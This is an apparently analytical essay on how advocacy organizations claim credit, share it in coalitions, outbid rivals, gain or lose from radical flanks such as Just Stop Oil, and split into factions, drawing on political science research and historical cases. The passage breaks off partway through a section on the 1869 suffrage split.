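Credit is easiest to claim for something small and local. Voters expect representatives to get dams built in their districts, so a member may get credit for a dam they had nothing to do with. But if one of the 535 members of Congress claims credit for the national highway program, hardly anyone will believe it, because voters assume that many members helped and can't easily check who did what. Mayhew makes an exception for small, well-informed audiences, such as the postal workers' unions of the 1960s, which watched the Post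 Office committees closely and gave money and volunteers to members who supported them on salary bills.

Movement organizations mostly seek large changes, which are the hardest to claim credit for with the general public. Foundation staff and legislative aides are more like the postal unions, because they can find out who did the work. An organization's own members are in between. They rarely know what happened in committee, but they chose the organization and probably trust it.

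Recent evidence about Congress suggests that doing good work is not enough to make voters aware of it. *Credit Claiming* (2025) cites a survey in which voters' impressions of their representative's effectiveness had essentially no correlation with a measured score. *Credit Claiming and Accountability* (2025), which draws on social media posts, newsletters and survey experiments, found that members who claim credit more often are more effective. People believed the claims and responded well to them, but few voters heard them. Advocacy groups may have an easier time being heard, since they can write to people who already support them.

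Credit also helps an organization remain distinct from its allies. *Political Organizations* (Wilson, 1995) argues that how people create and maintain an organization strongly affects its behavior. *Power to the Partner* (Dwidar, 2022), a draft book on lobbying coalitions, counts Wilson among the scholars who expected coalitions to be unlikely because groups need autonomy to survive and joint work endangers it. If donors can't tell a group's achievements from its partners', they have no particular reason to support that group.

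### Counterfactual credit and the Shapley value

Suppose that for a law to pass, an insider group must negotiate with legislators, and at least one of two outsider groups, A and B, must organize public pressure. All three groups act, and the law passes.

An organization's *counterfactual credit* is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Suppose a law needed an insider organization's help and pressure from either A or B, and both A and B applied pressure. The insider gets full credit because the law would have failed without it. A and B each get none because the other's pressure would have been enough, even though the law would have failed if both had been absent.

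The *Shapley value*, named after Lloyd Shapley, divides the credit differently. To calculate it, one lists every order in which the groups could join the campaign one at a time, gives full credit in each order to the group whose arrival makes the law possible, and averages the results. Three groups can join in six orders. The insider makes the law possible in the four orders where at least one outsider joins before it. A and B each do so in only one order, when they join second, after the insider. The insider therefore gets 2/3 of the credit and each outsider gets 1/6.

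If all three groups had been necessary, each could truthfully say that the law would have failed without it.

| | Insider | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either outsider is enough, counterfactual | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Either outsider is enough, Shapley | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 100% |
| All three necessary, counterfactual | 100% | 100% | 100% | 300% |
| All three necessary, Shapley | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 100% |

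*The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*, an essay on an online forum about effective charity, argues that each group's claim to full credit is correct, but that it is a mistake to add the claims up to 300 percent. Each claim is based on a world in which only that group is missing. If all three were missing, the world would still lose only one law.

The essay also warns against assuming that everyone else would have acted the same way if one group had been absent. If B joined the campaign only because A recruited it, there would have been no outside pressure without A, so A gets full counterfactual credit. If another group would have taken over the negotiations, the insider gets no counterfactual credit.

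Counterfactual credit also depends on whether one measures it before or after the vote. Suppose the insider is sure to do its part, and each outsider has an independent 60 percent chance of creating enough pressure. The law then has a 60 percent chance of passing with one outsider and an 84 percent chance with two. The second outsider adds 24 percentage points, but if both succeed, neither gets any credit in hindsight because the law would have passed without either one. A funder who judged only in hindsight would stop paying for the backup that made the law more likely to pass.

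### How groups can game each measure

Counterfactual credit rewards groups for being irreplaceable. A has full credit as long as it is the only outsider, but loses it all when B also succeeds. So a group whose funders rely on this measure has a reason to discourage allies who could do the same work.

A group can also claim more credit by waiting. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, imagines a donor who waits until a partner has paid for half of a project, treats the partner's gift as fixed, and then claims the whole result. An organization that endorses a bill just before the final vote can do the same. The Shapley value prevents this because it averages what each participant adds over every order in which they could have joined.

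Sempere mainly objects that counterfactual credit can lead allies to choose the wrong projects. Two donors with $1,000 each can jointly fund one project worth 15 units of benefit, or separately fund two projects worth 10 units each. Each donor's counterfactual credit is 15 for the joint project and 10 for a separate one, so both may choose the joint project, although the separate ones would produce 20 units in total. With Shapley values, each gets 7.5 for the joint project and 10 for a separate one.

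In a counterexample from the debate under the forum essay, a $2 action would rescue a project worth $1 billion, but the person taking it would receive only a billionth of the credit, or $1. Someone who compared that $1 with the $2 cost would let the project fail. (One reply was that a proper calculation would also subtract what the other contributors could have done with their resources.) The example suggests that the Shapley value is more useful for dividing credit afterward than for deciding whether to act.

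The Shapley value also depends on who counts as a separate organization. If A and B merged, the merged group and the insider would both be necessary, and each would get half. The outsiders' combined share would rise from 1/3 to 1/2 without any change in their work. If the insider instead split into a drafting group and a lobbying group, both necessary, the two together would get 5/6. In Sempere's invented vaccination campaign, a charity that sends reminders gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one body, but for only about 45,000 if it counts as ten necessary agencies.

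To calculate Shapley values, a funder would have to know what every possible combination of groups would have achieved. Three groups form seven combinations, and ten groups form 1,023. Most of these combinations never existed, so groups that disagree about credit could disagree just as much about what they would have achieved.

### Whose story survives

The public learns about victories from stories, and simple stories spread best. In *Claiming Credit*, a working paper that preceded a 2006 journal article, Meyer (2000) argues that the popular story of a victory affects later politics more than the scholarly consensus does, because people use it to judge whether protest is worth their time. An account that credits a dozen organizations, a recession and a new president may be accurate, but it gives people little reason to join any of those organizations.

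Meyer considers survival a great advantage for an organization, since a defunct group has no office to issue press releases or return reporters' calls. The NAACP can still explain how the civil rights movement succeeded, while SNCC collapsed long ago. Because moderate organizations tend to last longer, Meyer expects popular accounts to emphasize work through institutions and neglect mass protest.

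Credit is also easier to keep when a victory benefits a recognizable group. John Lewis, a former chairman of SNCC, presented his career in Congress as an achievement of the civil rights movement, and many others saw it that way. But politicians of every kind claim credit for benefits to everyone, such as cleaner air. Activists who take government jobs in arms control or environmental protection usually have to stop calling themselves activists, so their later successes do little for their movement's reputation.

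The American peace movement of the early 1980s got nearly no credit for the return of arms control or the fall of communism in Eastern Europe. Most of its organizations had faded before these events. Reagan's supporters credited American military spending and toughness, while Democrats in Congress, some of whom had earlier presented themselves as peace activists, credited 40 years of containment. Most activists accepted some version of these accounts. A Nebraska group called Cat Lovers Against the Bomb even dropped the 1982 demonstration of a million people in New York from its fundraising calendar, until Meyer wrote and asked the group to restore it.

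Meyer, who had argued the movement's case in print and was hardly neutral, cites research that found the movement had influenced policy. How much it contributed to the end of the Cold War is still open to dispute. The case is better evidence that activists lose such disputes when they have no organization to argue their side than it is of the movement's influence.

### How coalitions share credit

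Organized interests fight most of their major battles in coalitions, according to the publisher's description of Hula's *Lobbying Together* (1999). Dwidar cites Hula's finding that some members join to shape policy, while others want inside information or a way to show public support for an ally. Hula calls members with minor roles "specialists" and "tag alongs." They may give some technical advice, or do little more than lend their names to the coalition's letterhead. A tag-along can still show that letterhead to its own members as a sign that it is active.

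Heaney and Leifeld (2017), in *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions*, measured how common minor roles are. They studied 171 prominent groups in American health policy and asked representatives of 74 coalitions which members led the work. The average group belonged to 6.25 of these coalitions and was a leader in 1.53. If it told its supporters about all its coalitions, it would be describing work that others led about three quarters of the time, which its partners would notice even though its supporters might not.

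Organizations can share credit by campaigning under a joint name. In 2022, Kansans for Constitutional Freedom, a coalition of about 40 groups that included Planned Parenthood and the ACLU, defeated a state constitutional amendment that would have let legislators ban abortion. Voters saw one campaign, and each group could still tell its own supporters that it had taken part. Joint press releases and co-signed letters also name the partners without ranking them. Dwidar identified about 2,000 coalitions from co-signed public comments to federal agencies, reasoning that organizations, like people in teams, take credit for joint work.

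Some groups prefer a smaller share of the credit. Dwidar argues that social justice organizations use coalitions to help their most disadvantaged constituents, because their donors often see this work as narrow or controversial. A modest contribution to a joint effort attracts less notice and is easier to defend to those donors.

A coalition can also rotate its spokespeople so that reporters quote each member in turn. But reporters prefer sources they know, so the coalition may get less coverage, and its best-known member gives up the most publicity.

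Groups can also let a legislator take the credit. For the reasons Mayhew gives, legislators value credit highly, so a group can offer it in return for help. The insiders who matter for the next bill will still know who drafted this one, but the public learns only of the politician's role. In 2000 the Los Angeles councilwoman Jackie Goldberg used a swing vote on convention funding to win protesters a prime location. Meyer notes that news reports treated this as a personal bargaining success and never mentioned her long history as an activist.

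Groups that expect to work together again have a reason to share credit. Heaney and Geoffrey Lorenz studied 115 groups involved in the 2003 law that added drug coverage to Medicare. According to Washington Monthly's *How Interest Groups Really Gain Influence* (2013), they argue that a group's influence comes from its whole portfolio of coalitions rather than any single one. A group that takes too much credit in one coalition may be less welcome in the next. Heaney has also argued that an interest group's identity has several dimensions besides the issues it works on, which gives partners more ways to divide credit. For example, a nurses' association and a patients' group can support the same bill while each remains the recognized voice of its own members.

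### The costs of claiming and of silence

An organization that publicly claims a victory can lose more than its partners' goodwill. Meyer warns that visible success energizes opponents and makes supporters complacent. After Supreme Court decisions on abortion, groups on both sides often hold press conferences to announce that they have lost. The journalist Gregg Easterbrook argued in 1995 that environmentalists had won most of the political battles of the previous 20 years but did not say so publicly, because fundraising by mail depends on alarm. Environmentalists replied that he took the remaining problems too lightly.

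Claiming credit can also harm allies. A legislator who told voters that a decision was independent won't want a pressure group to boast of having forced it. Sometimes an ally is itself an embarrassment to the movement. Meyer and Deana Rohlinger, quoted in Backspace's *Myths and Movements* (2012), observe that popular origin stories let participants leave out complicated histories that could damage a movement's legitimacy.

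But an organization that doesn't claim credit may lose renewals and grants to one that does, and opponents may supply their own explanation for the victory. Activists who had opposed American intervention in Central America in the 1980s mostly judged themselves harshly, although the sociologist Christian Smith found that they had influenced policy. Meyer argues that because the movement offered no account of its own, the Reagan administration got the credit for the fall of Nicaragua's Sandinista government, which lost an election in 1990, after Reagan had left office. Meyer thinks such stories of futility make later campaigns on foreign policy harder to start.

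An organization that says "we won this" keeps most of the benefit, while some of the harm falls on its partners and allies. Saying "protest won this" benefits every organization in the movement, including those that said nothing. Organizations are therefore likely to exaggerate their own part and do too little to promote the movement's. They can avoid much of this problem by being specific. A group can say that its members' calls got the bill a hearing and that a partner's lawyers then rewrote the section on enforcement. Funders can encourage such accounts. A foundation that supports all three groups in the earlier example can ask each of them what the other two did and compare the answers.

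## Escalating demands among rival organizations

Organizations can also compete for supporters by demanding more than their rivals do. If one group wants slaughterhouses inspected more strictly, another can demand that they be closed and accuse the first of settling for too little. Political scientists call this outbidding, a term that also covers the escalation of tactics. They developed the theory to explain the behavior of ethnic parties and armed groups, but the reasoning applies to any organizations that depend on the same people.

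In this argument, two organizations seek support from the same people, who want leaders who will fight hard for them but can't directly observe how committed those leaders are. An extreme demand or act is evidence of commitment, because a half-hearted leader would not risk it. The more moderate organization then has to match its rival or lose supporters, and if it does, the rival can escalate again. Gun Owners of America makes this kind of appeal when it presents itself as the "no compromise" alternative to the larger National Rifle Association.

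Alvin Rabushka and Kenneth Shepsle set out an early version of the outbidding argument in *Politics in Plural Societies* (1972) to explain why parties that unite several ethnic groups tend to break up. Such a party has to compromise among its members, so a politician who appeals to only one ethnic group can promise that group more and accuse its leaders in the joint party of selling out. In the early 2000s Mia Bloom used similar reasoning to explain suicide bombings by Palestinian groups that were competing for public support. Andrew Kydd and Barbara Walter then listed outbidding among the main strategies of terrorism, and stressed the public's uncertainty about which group would best defend it. On this account, an attack that gains nothing from the enemy may still benefit the attackers if it impresses their own side.

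### When extremity attracts supporters

Competition does not always favor the more extreme group. Suppose the amount of change that 1,000 potential supporters want is spread evenly from 0 (almost none) to 100 (a complete ban). Organization A demands 50 and organization B demands 70. The table shows how many people would join A under three assumptions about how people choose.

| How people choose | A stays at 50 | A outdoes B with 71 | A's best demand below 70 |
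|---|---|---|---|
| The group closest to their own wishes | 600 | 295 | 695 (demanding 69) |
| The most demanding group within 10 points of their wishes | 200 | 390 | 600 (demanding 10) |
| The most demanding group within 30 points of their wishes | 200 | 590 | 400 (demanding 30) |

(In the last two rows, people reject a group only if it demands too much for them, never because it demands too little.)

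If people join the closest group, A gains by moving just below B, B then gains by moving just below A, and competition draws both toward the middle. In the other two rows, people treat a high demand as proof of commitment, but this alone does not cause outbidding. If they will tolerate only 10 points more than they want, A does best by making a very modest demand and leaving the enthusiasts to B. A does best by outdoing B only when they tolerate 30 points more. The two groups then have reason to keep outdoing each other until the demand reaches about 80, where the group that has fallen behind would attract more people by going back to 30.

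The argument can also fail at an earlier step, because an uncommitted organization can easily copy an extreme demand. A press release demanding a total ban takes an afternoon to write. The demand is evidence of commitment only if the organization loses something by making it, such as a major donor or access to legislators. Tactics that could put activists in prison are harder for an uncommitted organization to copy. Long-standing members may also have better evidence of commitment, such as the lawsuits a group has filed. And if supporters can belong to both organizations, the moderate one may not lose any of them. It can also respond by specializing in work its rival does not do.

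### Tests on armed groups

Researchers have tested outbidding mostly on terrorism, usually by checking whether countries with more militant groups have more attacks. In *Tug of War*, Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2025) list the main results, which conflict. Findley and Young (2012) found no relationship between competition and violence, three other studies found a positive one, and Polo and Welsh found that groups attacked civilian targets relatively less often when they were fighting rival groups. In *The Evidence*, a book chapter covering every country from 1970 to 2015, Conrad and Spaniel (2021) found more violence where more groups were active.

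The number of groups is a poor measure of competition. A weak government may allow both more groups and more attacks, even if the groups ignore one another. Two groups with different ideologies may also have no supporters in common to compete for. And competition could make attacks more shocking without making them more frequent, which a count of attacks would not show.

Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco closely studied one rivalry, between the Palestinian organizations Hamas and Fatah, instead of counting groups. In their model, each group decides every month whether to attack. It gains from being more popular than its rival but loses something by attacking. Popularity in the next month depends on current popularity and on who attacked. They estimated these gains, losses and effects on popularity from attack records and opinion surveys from 1994 to 2018, then used the model to estimate how each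 group would have behaved if it had expected no attacks from the other.

Violence from Hamas made Fatah 34 percent more violent than it would otherwise have been, as outbidding theory predicts. But from 1994 to 2001, when Fatah was much more popular, violence from Fatah made Hamas 4 percent less violent. An attack by Fatah moved public opinion more than an attack by Hamas did, so Hamas had less reason to join a contest it was likely to lose. After 2001, competition made Hamas more violent too.

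A rival can therefore discourage escalation as well as provoke it, and the two effects may cancel out in a study of many countries. This reconciles outbidding theory with the null results, but it also makes the theory harder to refute, since Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco conclude that it is consistent with a positive, negative or null relationship between competition and violence. Their own test is stricter, and in it their model fits the data better than one in which the groups do not compete for popularity or one in which they simply retaliate against each other. However, the model covers only one rivalry and cannot explain why Fatah's attacks were more effective.

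### Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil

Outbidding could have happened in British climate activism, a peaceful case. Extinction Rebellion became famous for disruptive protests, and British newspapers mentioned it more than 4,000 times in April 2019 alone. Just Stop Oil, founded in 2022, demanded an end to new oil and gas licenses through smaller, more provocative actions, such as blocking roads and throwing soup at a Van Gogh painting. According to *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026), Just Stop Oil quickly overshadowed Extinction Rebellion in the press.

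Extinction Rebellion moved to larger protests with less risk of arrest, although outbidding theory would predict that it would escalate to compete with Just Stop Oil. Novara Media's *Goodbye to Just Stop Oil. Or Is It?* (2025) reports that one of these protests drew 30,000 people to Parliament Square in April 2023. That crowd was at least a hundred times larger than any Just Stop Oil protest, yet Just Stop Oil's small actions got more coverage that month. Extinction Rebellion accepted the loss of attention and kept to its new approach.

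Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil may not have been true rivals, however. Novara Media notes that their personnel overlapped substantially, and argues that Extinction Rebellion could give up arrestable actions because Just Stop Oil had taken them over. On that reading, people who largely agreed were dividing up the work.

The case also shows that a group can gain by being extreme, even while most of the public dislikes it, if it appeals to a narrower audience. Only 16 percent of the British public had a favorable view of Just Stop Oil, but a small disruptive group can operate with a few donors and some activists willing to go to prison. Many such groups received money from the Climate Emergency Fund, an American funder.

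### How extreme groups affect support for moderate ones

The public's dislike of an extreme group may help or harm that group's moderate allies. Researchers call this the *radical flank effect*, a term the sociologist Herbert Haines introduced in research on donations to civil rights organizations. The effect is positive if the moderates look more reasonable by comparison, and negative if people blame them for what the extremists do.

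Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Each participant read about one group and then about a second, moderate group, whose description was the same for everyone. The first group had either moderate or radical tactics, and either a moderate or a radical agenda. In the climate experiment, the moderate tactics were peaceful marches, and the radical tactics were damaging fossil fuel companies' property and throwing stones at employees' cars.

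When the first group used radical tactics, average support for the moderate group was 5.25 instead of 5.01 in the animal rights experiment, and 73.2 instead of 69.3 in the climate experiment, which used a different scale. Both differences are about 0.14 standard deviations. About 54 percent of the time, a randomly chosen person who had read about radical tactics would rate the moderate group higher than a randomly chosen person who had not, compared with 50 percent if the tactics made no difference. Radical tactics reduced the first group's own support by more than they raised the moderate group's. In the animal rights experiment, the first group's support fell by 0.95 points, about four times the moderate group's gain.

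Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that having participants read the two descriptions in quick succession may exaggerate the contrast. Every participant also read about two groups, so the experiments show the effect of an ally becoming more radical, not of a new radical group appearing.

A survey about real protests gives similar but less certain results. In November 2022, Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for a week. Social Change Lab, a research organization, had the polling company YouGov question 1,415 people before and after the protests, and Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues published the study in 2024. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil rose more also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

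Most of that increase probably had other causes. For each extra point of awareness, support for Friends of the Earth rose by 0.09 points. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points, which would account for about 0.02 of the 0.06-point rise in average support. So even if the whole link is causal, the protests explain about a third of a small change. The United Nations climate conference took place at the same time and may explain much of the rest. People who followed the news more closely that week could also have learned more about both groups. Social Change Lab replies that if general climate news were responsible, greater awareness of Just Stop Oil would also have gone with greater support for climate policies, and it did not.

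Later experiments are less encouraging for moderates. Fuller and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, showed a representative sample of 8,001 French people either no protest or one of four protests, ranging from a peaceful march to damaging infrastructure. The extreme protests did not increase support for a more moderate group. They reduced support for the group responsible, willingness to join the climate movement and support for climate policies, and more extreme protests caused larger drops. The sample was nearly three times as large as those of Simpson and colleagues' two experiments combined, so the failure to find a benefit deserves considerable weight.

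*The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports two experiments. In the first, a violent ally raised support for a peaceful campus group from 3.36 to 4.12 on a seven-point scale, or half a standard deviation. *Replication of The Radical Flank* (Kane, 2025) repeated the experiment with 127 Americans and found almost no difference. That casts doubt on an effect as large as the original, but a study this small could easily miss an effect of 0.14 standard deviations.

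The moderate group's response to radicals may explain some of the disagreement. *They're going too far*, an Austrian experiment with 1,407 people, found that a moderate climate group gained support from the presence of radicals only when it distanced itself from their actions, not when it endorsed them. If this holds generally, moderates have an incentive to criticize radical allies in public. Doing so could win them public support but also start an open feud and drive away members who sympathize with the radicals.

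A radical group's effect on support for a moderate one also depends on the audience's politics. Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, studied German news coverage of Last Generation, which blocked roads, and Fridays for Future, which mostly held authorized marches. They used a language model to classify readers' comments about Fridays for Future on two newspapers' websites. For every ten additional articles about Last Generation in the previous 30 days, the odds of a more favorable comment rose by 7 percent at the left-leaning *Die Zeit* and fell by 5 percent at the right-leaning *Die Welt*. Over longer periods, the benefit among left-leaning readers disappeared. Their support grew with coverage of either group, but half as fast with coverage of Last Generation as with coverage of Fridays for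 Future. People who post comments are not typical readers, but a single online experiment could not have found this change over time.

A 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen, summarized in the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*, also found that radicals can help or harm moderates, and that harm is more likely when the radicals use violence. Together, the studies suggest that a radical ally sometimes gives moderates a small, short-lived gain, mostly among people already inclined to agree with them.

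The evidence on support for the cause itself is just as divided. In *The activist's dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) found that extreme protests reduced support for a movement's central cause in five of six experiments. But two experiments by Nylund and colleagues, reported in Anthropocene Magazine's *the backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), found that people turned against disruptive activists but not against the wider climate movement. British opinion fits the second result better, since concern about climate change stayed high throughout Just Stop Oil's campaign.

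### Extreme tactics and extreme demands

Almost all of this research concerns tactics, while advocacy groups more often try to outdo one another with demands. Simpson and colleagues are an exception, because they varied tactics and demands separately. In their animal rights experiment, the radical demand was to end all human use of animals, and the moderate one was to improve conditions on farms. In their climate experiment, the radical demand was to end fossil fuel use within a year, and the moderate one was to phase out its main uses over 15 years. Radical tactics increased support for the moderate group in both experiments, but radical demands did not reliably do so in either.

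In the animal rights experiment, the radical agenda still reduced support for the group that adopted it by 1.93 points, twice as much as radical tactics did. A group that tries to outdo its rivals by escalating only its demands may therefore lose public support without making its allies look any more reasonable.

Outside an experiment, the public may not know what an extreme group is demanding. In a small survey in July 2023, Berglund and colleagues found that 83 percent of respondents had heard of Just Stop Oil, but only 17 of 250 could describe its demand reasonably accurately. Many thought it wanted to stop all fossil fuel use immediately. A group that uses disruptive tactics may therefore become known for extreme demands it never made.

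Legislators and their staff usually know the demands much better than the public does. If one group asks for a ban and another for mandatory testing, a legislator may see testing as a compromise, even if voters have heard of neither proposal. The experiments do not test this, because they measured how much ordinary people liked each group, not which proposal officials would accept.

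## Factions and splits within organizations

Moderates and radicals often start out in the same organization. Kretschmer's *Conflict and Factionalism in Peace Movements* distinguishes three degrees of conflict between them. Infighting is disagreement over what the group stands for and how it should act. It becomes factionalism when the two sides organize as rivals, and schism when one of them formally leaves.

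Ghaziani and Kretschmer describe two schisms in the early years of the National Organization for Women (NOW). NOW's radical East Coast chapters persuaded it to support abortion rights, and a group of conservative members from Ohio walked out of a conference and later founded the Women's Equity Action League. NOW then endorsed the Equal Rights Amendment, which would have invalidated the special labor protections for women that unions had long defended. Many members with union ties left, and they already had another organization to return to. Within a few years the League also adopted abortion rights, but it continued as a separate organization.

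### Staying or leaving

In their 1966 article, Zald and Ash wrote that a varied membership makes splits likely, as do leaders whose authority rests on doctrine. Such leaders hold their positions because they interpret the doctrine correctly, so anyone with a rival interpretation threatens them. For example, research that Kretschmer cites found that the presence of absolute pacifists, who reject force under all circumstances, regularly led to bitter factionalism in peace movements because they could not compromise on that belief. Zald and Ash also expected exclusive organizations to split more often than inclusive ones, because a dissatisfied member of an inclusive group can join a second group without leaving the first.

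In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that dissatisfied members can leave, which he called exit, or protest from within, which he called voice. Loyalty makes them try protest before leaving. Leaders listen more carefully to critics who might leave, but if leaving is too easy, the most demanding members go early and are no longer there to press for change. A faction can use voice and exit together by campaigning for control while threatening to take its supporters elsewhere.

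A larger budget can make leaving an organization more attractive to a faction, even if its grievances haven't changed. In an invented example, a faction has a 25 percent chance of winning control of its organization if it stays. If it leaves, it will take 30 percent of the income but have to spend $60,000 a year on an office. With a total income of $1 million, staying gives the faction an expected $250,000 to spend as it likes, and leaving gives it $240,000. If the income doubles, staying is worth $500,000 and leaving $540,000. Leaving is now worth more because the office still costs $60,000.

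Kretschmer reports that in many movements, splits are common when money and recruits are plentiful, because a new group can survive and members have less reason to settle their differences. Such splits attract little notice, since the parent organization usually survives too.

In the example, a smaller budget makes leaving less attractive. With a budget of $600,000, staying is worth $150,000 to the faction and leaving only $120,000. A split during a decline therefore needs another cause, such as a fight over whose program to cut. If the leaders use the cuts to weaken the faction, and its chance of winning control falls to 15 percent, staying is worth $90,000 and the faction is better off leaving. The example includes only money, though, and members who think their leaders have betrayed the cause may leave even at a financial loss.

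### Pressures from outside

Deborah Balser (1997) looked outside organizations for the causes of their splits. She compared the student group Students for a Democratic Society (SDS), SNCC, the American Federation of Labor (AFL) and the radical environmental group Earth First!. According to Ghaziani and Kretschmer, she found four kinds of outside conditions important: political opportunities, repression and other forms of social control, the supply of resources, and relations with other movement organizations.

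Changes in political opportunity split both Students for a Democratic Society (SDS) and the American Federation of Labor (AFL) by forcing members to decide questions they had been able to leave open. As SDS lost opportunities in the late 1960s, one wing became more willing to use violence, while its opponents argued that throwing rocks and bottles at the police only turned the public against them. The AFL's opportunities improved when a 1935 federal law protected the right to organize. Several AFL unions wanted to recruit everyone in the mass-production industries, whatever their trade, but the craft unions that dominated the federation resisted. The AFL suspended the dissident unions in 1936, and in 1938 they founded the Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO).

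Victories and access to officials can also cause splits. Kretschmer notes that after a victory, people who wanted only that change leave, and the rest have to agree on a new goal. In the 1980s campaign to freeze nuclear weapons, moderates lobbied politely for small cuts in weapons spending to keep elected officials receptive, while radicals broke into secure areas, hammered on weapons and poured their own blood on them.

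Repression also divides leaders over how much risk to take. Some want to avoid tactics that provoke the authorities, and others want to use whatever works. According to Kretschmer, Balser found that decentralized organizations tolerate internal dissent well while their surroundings are stable. When threats multiply, members press one another to unite, and differences they used to tolerate can split the organization. Zald and McCarthy expect the same threats to make *separate* organizations cooperate more. The two claims are compatible because allied organizations can share a legal defense fund and still keep their own tactics, but a single organization under attack has to choose one policy for everyone.

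Rapid recruitment brings in people who did not choose the group's original rules and have few friends among the founders. SDS encouraged all members to take part in decisions, which became much harder as it grew. The Clamshell Alliance, which opposed nuclear power, broke up over a similar problem. In Mobilization for Survival, an antinuclear umbrella group formed in 1977, local environmental activists soon outnumbered the older peace organizations and got far more news coverage. They pushed the group to oppose nuclear power as well as nuclear weapons, and the older members thought the newcomers had no coherent plan. Founders and newcomers can also disagree about when to stop. *Social Movements and Social Movement Organizations* points out that an end to repression may satisfy new recruits but not founders who made large sacrifices for a complete victory.

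The issue that sets off a split may not be its underlying cause. *Splitting to Survive*, a study of Irish republicanism, notes that factions usually form around calls to change policies or practices, but that the sides often follow much older divisions. All four organizations in Balser's comparison split, so the comparison cannot show how many others faced the same pressures and stayed together.

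### Gamson's 53 groups

The best-known evidence that splits do harm comes from William Gamson's *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), which studied a random sample of 53 American groups that had challenged some part of the established order between 1800 and 1945. According to Fuller's summary in *What Works?* (2005), 49 percent of the groups succeeded, meaning that they won most or all of the new advantages they sought. Groups that had schisms were less likely to succeed, and Gamson concluded that factionalism deserves its "sorry reputation." A 1992 reanalysis by Frey and colleagues confirmed that groups with schisms succeeded less often.

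He measured factionalism only by whether a group had formally split, so a group whose members fought for years but stayed together counted the same as one whose members always agreed. The comparison is therefore about splits, although later writers often cite it as evidence about quarrels in general. It also misses the damage that quarrels do without a split. According to research that Ghaziani and Kretschmer cite, feminists in the 1980s and 1990s disagreed so strongly about pornography that their organizations stayed out of the main policy campaigns on it, and religious conservatives gained from their absence.

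A larger difficulty is that failure may cause splits. Suppose 50 of 100 groups succeed and 50 fail, for reasons unrelated to unity. Once the outcome is clear, 10 of the successful groups split, and so do 30 of the failed ones, whose members blame each other. Only 25 percent of the groups that split were successful (10 of 40), compared with 67 percent of those that did not (40 of 60), even though no split did any harm. To rule out this explanation, a researcher would need to know whether each group's prospects were already poor when its members began to divide. Reanalyzing the same 53 groups with better statistics does not rule it out unless the data include that timing.

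A group's goals may also cause both splits and failure. Steedly and Foley (1979), in *The success of protest groups*, reanalyzed Gamson's sample and found that groups that threatened to replace or destroy established groups usually failed, while groups with many strong allies did better. A group that wants to overthrow its opponent may have more doctrine to quarrel over than one that wants a wage increase, and it would probably have failed even without a split.

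In Gamson's data, centralized groups with a clear hierarchy were less likely to split than decentralized ones. But exclusive groups split no more often than inclusive ones, contrary to what Zald and Ash had expected. Zald and McCarthy accept this result and suggest that people had believed otherwise because the two halves of an exclusive organization tend to fight bitterly after a split, and observers remember the fight.

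### Three partings

Zald and McCarthy base this suggestion on three cases. In the first, a faction of the Sierra Club's leadership, headed by executive director David Brower, lost several debates about tactics. Brower resigned in 1969 after his candidates lost the election for the club's board, and he founded Friends of the Earth to lobby more aggressively. The Sierra Club lent the new group its mailing list. Friends of the Earth drew many of its supporters from the club, and the two still worked together on several projects. Some of the Friends of the Earth staff soon left to set up a lobbying office without members.

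SDS began as the youth branch of the League for Industrial Democracy, an older socialist education group. The League supported SDS steadily on the condition that it follow the League's tactics and, above all, its rules on who could join. SDS chose to leave instead, in 1965. Zald and McCarthy report no open conflict between the two groups and note that they did not seek the same supporters. Their account understates the friction, since in 1962 the League changed the locks on the SDS office in a dispute over communism. But by the time they separated, neither had much reason to fight the other.

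The third case is the Nation of Islam's murderous conflict with Malcolm X's organization. After Malcolm X left in 1964, the Nation saw his new group as a competitor for its members and went to court to evict him from the house where he lived, which the Nation owned.

From these cases, Zald and McCarthy propose that the exclusivity of a group's membership and its connections to organizations outside the movement both affect how bitter the aftermath of a split is. Outside connections could restrain a group because its partners there would dislike a feud. Three cases cannot separate the two factors, since the Nation of Islam was both exclusive and isolated while the other groups were neither. Adding the AFL and the woman suffrage movement makes the test slightly more stringent.

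| Split | Did members have to choose? | Outside connections | Aftermath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nation of Islam and Malcolm X, 1964 | Yes | Few | Deadly conflict |
| AFL and CIO, 1930s | Yes | Many | Long rivalry, merger in 1955 |
| Sierra Club and Friends of the Earth, 1969 | No | Many | Cooperation |
| League for Industrial Democracy and SDS, 1965 | No | Many | Little contact or conflict |
| Woman suffrage organizations, 1869 | No | Many | Long rivalry, merger in 1890 |

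The labor split suggests that exclusive membership can produce a long conflict even between groups with good connections to politicians and employers. The suffrage split fits the hypothesis badly, because the leaders feuded for two decades even though a woman could support both organizations. They had disagreed over a question of principle and insulted one another in public. Personal grievances may also explain part of the violence in the Nation of Islam, since Malcolm X had publicly accused its leader, Elijah Muhammad, of fathering children with young secretaries. The hypothesis is a reasonable guide to how much two groups have to fight over, but it doesn't account for how they treated each other before the split.

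### The suffrage movement, 1869 to 1890

After the Civil War, the American Equal Rights Association campaigned for both Black Americans and women to have the vote. It broke up in 1869 over the Fifteenth Amendment, which prohibited states from denying the vote because of race but did not mention sex. Elizabeth Cady Stanton and Susan B. Anthony opposed the amendment, and Stanton used openly racist arguments against it. The two founded the National Woman Suffrage Association. A few months later, Lucy Stone and others who supported the amendment founded the American Woman Suffrage Association.

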